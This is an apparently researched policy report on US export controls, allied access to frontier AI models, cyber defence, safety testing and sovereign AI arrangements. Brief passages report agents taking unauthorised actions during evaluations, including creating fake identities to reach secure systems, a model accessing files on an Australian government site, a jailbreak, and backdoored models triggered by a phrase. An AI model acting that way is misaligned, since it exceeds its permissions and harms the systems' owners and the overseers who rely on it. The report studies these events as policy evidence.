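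Developers had less reason to decline government requests after 12 June, when Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that the first partners appeared to be American companies only. The administration had approved a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A Japanese or British software firm therefore waited about 12 days or more for a model that some American competitors were already using.

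A 12-day delay matters little to most businesses but more to people who defend computer networks. Future delays could be longer, and allies have no published rule they could use to predict their length.

The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework for these releases in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Unknowns include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests models before release.

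Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, so the two are not independent sources for the description, and the center is a progressive think tank openly hostile to the administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, made much the same argument in June. "Licensing" accurately describes what Commerce did to Anthropic. It fits OpenAI's case more loosely, because OpenAI agreed to a request and could in theory have refused. The difference matters little abroad, because in both cases the American government decided when foreigners could use the model.

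The government has a reasonable case for keeping its tests for hacking ability secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn what officials worry about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a model will face review. Allied buyers could use the same threshold to work out which models might reach them late.

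### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued the long-promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. American export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips, but those companies could still rent time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. One operator under scrutiny is Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with data centres in Malaysia. It spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

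Part of the new rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia or about 20 other places. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 12 million is equal to about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure.

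That is a small number for a modern data centre. Japan's Noetra plans to use about 27,500 processors. But the threshold counts only the computing power that goes to the restricted companies, so a German data centre with no such customers can keep buying chips without a licence.

The German operator would still have more paperwork, because it must be able to tell its suppliers who its customers are and who owns them. If it declines or cannot do so, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. If the operator later begins renting enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An ally that buys the hardware outright is therefore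 still subject to American law, though the chips keep running.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Singapore a close defence partner.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the likely effect as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips freely while local operators must apply. The Singaporean government said it was talking to American officials about "trusted access" for its companies.

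If a Thai ministry wants to run an open-weight model on its own new servers, its supplier needs a US licence for the chips. If the ministry rents the same computing power from Microsoft, Microsoft can import the chips under the exemption. Running AI locally gives the ministry more control, but the rule makes it slower and less certain than importing AI as a service, even though the ministry has nothing to do with China. Commerce may approve most Thai applications, but a ministry cannot count on that when it signs a building contract.

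The commerce secretary can extend the same requirement to more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Earlier press reports put Norway, a founding member of NATO, on the list, but published accounts of the final rule do not include it. Commerce has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

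The Emirates kept their favourable terms. Most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and buyers on its approved list need none. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that the November rule repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its controls on model weights. This formally ends the second-tier status of Poland and the Baltic states. It also removes the Biden administration's general scheme for controlling exports of model weights, although Commerce can try other powers, as the Anthropic order showed.

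Some of the November rule may not last. It departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of it without the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported but which has not become law. The rule was scheduled to take effect on publication, on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to restricted companies would have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February, to get a licence.

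### A consistent aim or improvisation?

The administration describes its policy as consistent. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The exports programme fits the aim of sharing AI, and the November rule fits the aim of keeping it from adversaries. Even the Anthropic order can fit, if officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreign intelligence services dangerous hacking abilities.

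If the aim has been consistent, countries that pose similar risks should get similar treatment. Comparing how five countries fared under the chip rules partly tests this.

| Country | Tie to the United States | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Position after the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty ally | No cap | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Poland | Treaty ally | Cap | No country-wide licence requirement |
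| Thailand | Treaty ally | Cap | Licence, unless the recipient is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Partner | Cap | No licence for approved buyers |
| China | Rival | Barred | Case-by-case licences for some older chips |

The risk that chips will reach China, rather than treaty status, explains some of the pattern, such as the different treatment of Poland and Thailand. It does not explain all of it, because Commerce itself began considering sales to China in January 2026. Chinese customers can now apply to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. Among other conditions, the sales must not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. Allied customers have no such protection, so Chinese orders could leave them short of chips.

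A defender of the policy could answer that the newest chips remain off limits to China, and that selling older ones keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, made a version of this argument when he said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The argument is coherent, but it makes selling American products an aim in its own right, not just a reward for trustworthy partners. The exemption for American cloud companies in Southeast Asia and the Emirates' promised investment suggest the same.

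The timing looks much less consistent. The administration called the old rule harmful on the day it stopped enforcing it, then took 18 months to replace it. Commerce required a licence for two models ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of models. When BIS announced the November rule, it said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule came out four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his reported ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal may have hastened the rule but did not cause it, since Chinese companies were already trying to book foreign computing capacity before the rule came out.

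The claim that US policy has a consistent aim therefore holds up fairly well for chips, provided that the aim includes winning sales for American companies. Officials changed their methods abruptly, but an ally could have guessed most of the results from how much computing power it rented to Chinese firms, who owned its data centres and what it could offer Washington. Policy on models is better described as improvised. The government has used a voluntary scheme, a private request and an export order within a single month, and the framework that should connect them is secret. A cloud company in Warsaw can read the chip rule and send BIS its objections by 19 January, but to find out when it can use the next frontier model it has to ask the developer, who may not know.

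## What unequal access does to cyber defence and safety testing

Waiting for a new model is riskier when the model is good at finding software flaws. Organisations in the United States and allied countries run many of the same operating systems, browsers and network devices, so a single flaw can expose all of them. Whoever finds it first can fix it, report it to the maker, or keep it secret and use it to break into systems. An ally without the model must search the same software with weaker tools.

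The ally still gets some protection, because when an American company fixes its own product, a hospital in Lyon can install the update too. The hospital has to hurry, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Software that only one country uses is harder to protect. No American vendor will check the British benefits system, for example, so British officials have to arrange the checks themselves. Two British government pilots have used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

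### Which allies received Mythos

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The total does not show how many of those flaws an older model would have missed, and it is weak evidence of how well the model can exploit them. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. An ally that gets the model but hires no more engineers may mostly add to its list of unfixed flaws.

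On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic did not name them, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a partial list reported by the Financial Times. The countries listed are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands. The named recipients include NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom.

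The list also includes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been offered a place but was probably still negotiating when the June export order came. A place for ENISA alone would not have given the model to the national agencies that defend government networks. Poland and the Baltic states, which the Diffusion Rule had put in its second tier, are not among the countries named.

Ten days after the expansion, the export order cut foreign partners off from Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only American organisations received it. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company said it was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible. A South Korean chipmaker could therefore belong to Glasswing but have an older model than its American competitors.

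### The dispute over British testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no access to Mythos 5.1 either. The British government set up the institute in 2023 and granted it £240 million in 2025, or about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it examine models before release. Its researchers test what a model can do, how people might misuse it and how well its safeguards hold.

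In August the institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business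 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and called this its policy for "every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished their own tests first. It is consistent with the June executive order, which lets the government see a model before other trusted partners do.

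If so, the request made Britain wait but did not exclude it permanently. A delay can still undermine this kind of testing, because a developer needs the results early enough to change the model or its safeguards. If the American review takes up most of the time before release, AISI may find a problem too late for the developer to fix it before launch.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. The Telegraph credited Narayan's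 lobbying, but Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives talk.

Britain thus regained access it had used for years, but without any published guarantee of keeping it. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

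### What allies learned about the cryptographic weaknesses

Allies can also depend on Washington to learn what American models have discovered. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now used to secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch that keeps the same algorithm cannot fix them. Users need to move to post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics and that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.

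The companies said in the joint statement, which OpenAI and others published, that they had promptly told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew before its allies did.

American agencies had given a public warning three days earlier. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the new algorithms (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Some American companies already knew more than the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security firm Cloudflare, said "we were briefed on something" (LBC, *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*).

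The clearest evidence that an ally was warned privately comes from Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

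Australia probably received a warning too. On 2 December, the same day as the American announcement, its signals intelligence agency alerted government bodies and large companies that advanced models could find weaknesses in some traditional asymmetric algorithms, the type that protects bank payments and email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the next day that Australia was in close contact with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (Tin Tức TTXVN's *Australia đẩy mạnh 'lá chắn' chống AI bẻ khóa*). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), however, gives only general advice and mentions no American briefing.

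Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said it was acting on recent publications by AI companies and American security agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). Presse Augsburg's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* reported that the BSI also said it could not rule out "public or non-public" results that endangered cryptography. On 4 December, the BSI's French counterpart, ANSSI, published an analysis of different work, a set of papers in which Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on some of the new algorithms. The attack has no practical use because it would take more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations.

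Neither agency appears to have confirmed a private briefing. Governments often keep such briefings secret, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that Germany and France were left out. The public record is consistent with the United States telling some Five Eyes partners before its other allies.

An ally without a briefing still heard the main advice, to adopt post-quantum cryptography quickly, but it lacks the information to decide which systems to replace first. ANSSI, for instance, recommends combining a proven older algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If the older algorithm has one of the newly discovered weaknesses, the combination gives less protection than its users think. Delay also does some harm even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

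Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, and Canada has kept 2031. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Germany may shorten its timetable. A state has much more old equipment to replace than an AI company, so the later deadlines do not prove that governments are complacent. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

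### Restricting access or sharing it

The risk of theft is a serious argument for restricting access. Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, according to a Financial Times report cited in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves might also take any code-breaking methods the companies discover. If the companies or Washington shared those methods with 20 allied governments, spies could try to steal them from any of those governments too.

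A foreign user with API access, or someone who takes over the account, could use the model to attack other people's systems, although granting that access does not create another copy of the weights to steal. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Nine days later, Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5.

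Testing can also cause harm. In September Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. Incidents like this are a reason to set strict rules for every tester, but not to let American testers go first.

The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

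A similar argument applies against withholding models from allies. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, withholding them delays attackers by months at most, and allied defenders need the models during those months to find flaws before attackers do.

Allies share enemies and suppliers, which strengthens the case for wider access. Macron argued for wider access to Mythos so that Europeans could protect their energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Americans would also benefit, because the South Korean firms Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres, and an intruder in their networks could disrupt American customers.

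Independent checks matter because the US government has its own interests. Global Times says the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired, and an ally that relies on it for warnings cannot easily tell when it does so. AISI can at least test a model itself and compare the results with what the developer and the US government have said.

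On balance, the United States has a good case for keeping attack methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding models from allied security agencies and software makers. An agency replacing a weak algorithm needs to know which algorithm is weak, but rarely how to break it. Supervised API access would let defenders get most of the models' benefit without giving them the weights.

### Would more frontier developers make AI safer?

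An ally with its own frontier developer would not need American permission to test or use that developer's models. Its officials could inspect the training process, which outside testers rarely see in full, and its researchers could check American companies' claims about their systems. If the developer found a cryptographic weakness, it would presumably tell its own government first.

More developers would also spread power more widely. Al Majalla argues that the United States can now decide which allies use the strongest models, in which fields and on what conditions. It adds that the leading companies help to shape the rules for their industry, and that complex rules favour firms large enough to afford compliance. A wider choice of suppliers would weaken the influence of both the United States and these companies, and a hidden fault in one company's model would affect fewer governments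 at once.

The main drawback of building AI at home is that more organisations would have dangerous weights to protect. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14 percent with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and about 34 percent with eight. The 5 percent is invented, and real thefts would not be independent, but a spy needs to steal from only one developer. If Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet keep out foreign intelligence services, a smaller national company is unlikely to do better.

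Coordination would get harder too. Before the December announcement, two companies and one government had to agree on what to publish. If there were eight developers in six countries, any one could publish too early, or a government could keep a discovery for its spies. Rival national developers would also have more reason to shorten their safety tests, because a government that had spent billions catching up would want results.

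The arguments for and against an ally building its own AI both apply fully only if its developers nearly catch up with the frontier. Stealing a model two years behind the best would gain a thief little, since stronger open-weight models may already be free to download. But such a model would also do little to reduce the ally's dependence on American suppliers for cyber defence.

Independent testing does not require a national developer. Britain built AISI without a British-owned frontier company (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American firm), and the institute's £66 million a year is far less than frontier models cost to train. But its access to models depends on voluntary agreements and American goodwill. If safety were the only aim, allies would probably gain more from firm rights to test American models than from several new frontier developers with weak security.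 The case for new developers is stronger if Washington refuses to grant those rights, or if an ally worries more about concentrated American power than about model theft.

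## Running foreign models under local control

An ally that cannot get firm promises of access from Washington can still choose where a foreign model runs and who operates it. Some arrangements keep data in the country but let the supplier end the service, while others give the buyer a copy of the weights.

### Five arrangements compared

The table assumes that the API, the cloud and the licensed model come from American companies.

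| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can switch it off | Whose courts can demand data | Who supplies updates | How far it trails the best API model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access, data kept in the country | Supplier | Supplier or US government | Local and American | Supplier, automatically | Not at all, if the newest model is on offer there |
| US company's "sovereign cloud" | Supplier or cloud operator | Supplier or US government, less directly if a local firm runs it | Local, and American unless a local firm has real control | US company | Little, if the cloud carries the newest models |
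| Licensed model on a disconnected local server | Customer, under licence | Nobody remotely, but the licence can run out | Local | Supplier, by delivering new copies | One or more versions |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Customer | Nobody remotely | Local | Developer, if it keeps publishing | Some months, more on certain tasks |
| Foreign open-weight model retrained locally | Customer | Nobody remotely | Local | Local engineers, using new foreign bases | Often further overall, but it may lead on its own task |

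Keeping data in the country is the easiest of these to arrange. OpenAI, for example, lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally. That helps a health ministry comply with privacy rules, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them too, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic rather than the platforms.

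Local storage does not keep American courts out either. The US CLOUD Act allows American authorities, under certain conditions, to demand data from American companies even when the data are abroad. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that this covers data held in EU data centres. Customers can make stored files unreadable to the cloud company by encrypting them and keeping the keys. But a model normally needs an unencrypted prompt to produce an answer, so the text is exposed during processing unless the hardware protects data in use, a technique called confidential computing.

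A disconnected server prevents remote shutdown and keeps the data out of the supplier's reach. But the customer has to bring in each new version by hand, and the supplier or its government can refuse to provide one. An open-weight model usually has no expiry date, but the customer must find its own support. None of the five arrangements removes the need for imported chips.

### What companies sell as sovereign

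Companies market many of these arrangements as "sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, written for Stanford HAI by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), surveys the flagship programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, and a looser selection of smaller firms around the world.

The survey included a programme only if the company presented it as a matter of sovereignty. An Nvidia project had to be called an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a ready-made AI data centre. The survey excluded Amazon's ordinary option to keep data in one region because Amazon did not market it as sovereign. The survey relies on public information, mostly from the companies themselves, so it is more reliable on what is for sale than on how well the products would hold up in a dispute with Washington.

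By June 2026 the researchers had found AI factories in 25 countries and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts OpenAI's models to local needs and sometimes helps to finance data centres. OpenAI's customers do not get the models' weights. They also depend on the company's plans, as when OpenAI shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain on its own initiative.

The survey divides sovereign clouds into three types:

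- **Run by the American company.** The company owns and operates everything, and adds software controls over where data go and who can read them. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that American law still applies.
- **Run by a local firm.** S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology. Bleu, a French joint venture, does the same with Microsoft's. The aim is to put a French company in charge of the data, so that an American demand to Google or Microsoft cannot reach them.
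- **Disconnected.** The cloud runs in the customer's own building or another secure site, with local staff and no link to the supplier's global network. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main users. Some of these systems may be less isolated than the name suggests, but many are classified, so outsiders cannot check.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. Only EU residents operate it and it is separate from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues think it offers weaker legal protection than the French ventures. The French ventures also use American software. If the US government banned updates, S3NS could probably keep its machines running for a while, but without Google's security fixes.

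Smaller companies often advertise themselves as a way to escape the American giants, but all those in the survey still had notable foreign dependencies, such as Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese manufacturing, Microsoft's cloud or another country's model. Sovereign Australia AI, a start-up that wants to train a model on Australian data, relies on Nvidia's chips. These companies generally use "sovereign" to mean that a system runs in the customer's country and under its law, wherever the parts come from.

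Meinhardt and colleagues recommend that governments stop treating sovereignty as an end in itself and buy products that widen their choices without losing access to frontier models. For this, they favour open-weight models and domestic capacity for critical functions. They do not say how to measure choice, but a buyer could start by estimating the cost of switching suppliers. For example, moving from Nvidia's chips to AMD's can mean rewriting a lot of code, and a ministry should know roughly how much before it signs a contract.

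### Whose models countries adapt

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. According to its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), most of the projects that develop models and disclose a base model started from a foreign open-weight one. Three-fifths of those foreign base models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, with France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. About 40 percent of all the projects that develop models train them from scratch.

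Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model. Thailand is the only US treaty ally among the six.

The index counts projects, not users, so it doesn't measure how many people rely on Qwen or Llama. Llama's lead may also partly reflect projects that chose it a year or two ago. A government starting now faces a different market, in which most of the best open models are Chinese.

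A model that is weaker overall can be the best base for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino retrained Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and the retrained model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A ministry could retrain a foreign model in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of such retraining at less than $10 million per model, though local engineers must repeat much of the work whenever they move to a newer base.

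### The security of Chinese open weights

Running Chinese weights on a local server carries different risks from using a Chinese API, which sends every prompt to a company under Chinese law. A file of weights cannot send anything by itself, but the software that runs it might, so the operator has to check that software and restrict its internet access.

Hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to rule out. Researchers have trained models that act normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt and then, for example, write insecure code. Nobody can yet reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights. There appears to be no public proof that a Chinese developer has planted one, but an army planning for a conflict with China would be unwise to rely on that lack of proof.

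There is better evidence on hacking ability. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
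| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Attacks that ran the attacker's own code, using 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine | 0 | About 20 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

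Kimi K3 would therefore be a much weaker substitute for a withdrawn American model for an ally's cyber defenders. The results give little reason not to use it to summarise documents. Banning the ally's ministries from using it would not reduce the threat from attackers, who can download it anyway.

Governments could also restrict the supply. China might stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open weights. Such limits could prevent an ally from running Qwen on a rented American cloud. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral were among the companies that publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

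### The EU's four levels of sovereignty

The EU is trying to make "sovereign" a label that public buyers can check. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would set four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market and that EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

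Each government would assess the risks of its public services and decide which level each use needs. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The expected shares of government data come from Digital Magazin and, for level 4, from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

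| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, with equipment and data normally in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Yes, through an EU subsidiary | 70% |
| 2 | Independent audit, staff and support in the EU, and safeguards against foreign access or shutdown | Yes, if it can prove that the safeguards work | 20% |
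| 3 | No control from outside the EU, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission approves the United States | 9% |
| 4 | As level 3, with no foreign control over how the software develops | No | About 1% |

Level 2 may be the hardest to audit. An American-owned provider would have to show that neither its parent company nor the US government could interrupt the service, and that it would not have to enforce American sanctions that EU law does not recognise. A promise to go to court would hardly be enough, so the provider would probably need an arrangement like the French ventures, in which the American company does not run the machines.

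The Commission could open level 3 to providers from approved countries. Among other conditions, an approved country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that hold back state-of-the-art technology. The United States seems unlikely to meet that test after the June order, although Digital Magazin describes a report that the proposal could still admit American companies. Companies from other allies outside the EU, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, would need approval too.

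Even at level 4, the top level, the criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so a cloud could qualify while running entirely on Nvidia chips. The criteria also do not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether such a cloud could offer a retrained Llama.

The proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November, but it is not yet Parliament's position. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they fear the Commission's version would allow "label shopping" between member states, and that they want accredited auditors to apply common standards. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also replace national decisions on which level each sector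 needs with a single EU list, and extend the levels to critical activities of private companies. The law would apply a year after entering into force, so it will probably not bind buyers before 2028.

European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study by the think tank ECIPE puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the study's total would fall on private companies, which the proposal does not cover from the start but allows the Commission to include later.

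Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with the University of Amsterdam, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. The expected split of government data supports this view, because American-owned providers could compete for levels 1 and 2, which would cover about 90 percent of it.

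### Can local control deepen dependence?

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) go further in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, arguing that measures meant to secure sovereignty may entrench dependence. They wrote the article for a series with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies.

Their main example is Lovable, a Stockholm company worth $6.6 billion whose software builds websites and apps from written instructions. It sends those instructions to models from Anthropic and Google, so it pays these American suppliers more as it grows. The suppliers set much of its costs and can copy its best ideas, and in April Anthropic appeared to be testing its own app builder. A government that subsidises companies like Lovable therefore also subsidises demand for American models. Kaltheuner and Saari accept that such companies could in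 theory switch to open models, but expect financial ties and technical habits to make that difficult.

The same could happen with sovereign clouds. A ministry that moves to a French-run version of Microsoft's cloud will write its software for Microsoft's tools and train its staff on them. After five years it may have better legal protection but find it harder to leave. The ECIPE study supports this, though its sponsor wants a weaker law. Rewriting software accounts for 69 percent of the costs it estimates, and moving will cost more after another decade of building on the same platforms.

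*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies selling sovereignty get to define it. It compares today's suppliers with the Western oil companies that operated in the Middle East under concessions in the twentieth century, and recommends measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. For a sovereign cloud, a government could check whether local staff can repair and update it without the American company's help.

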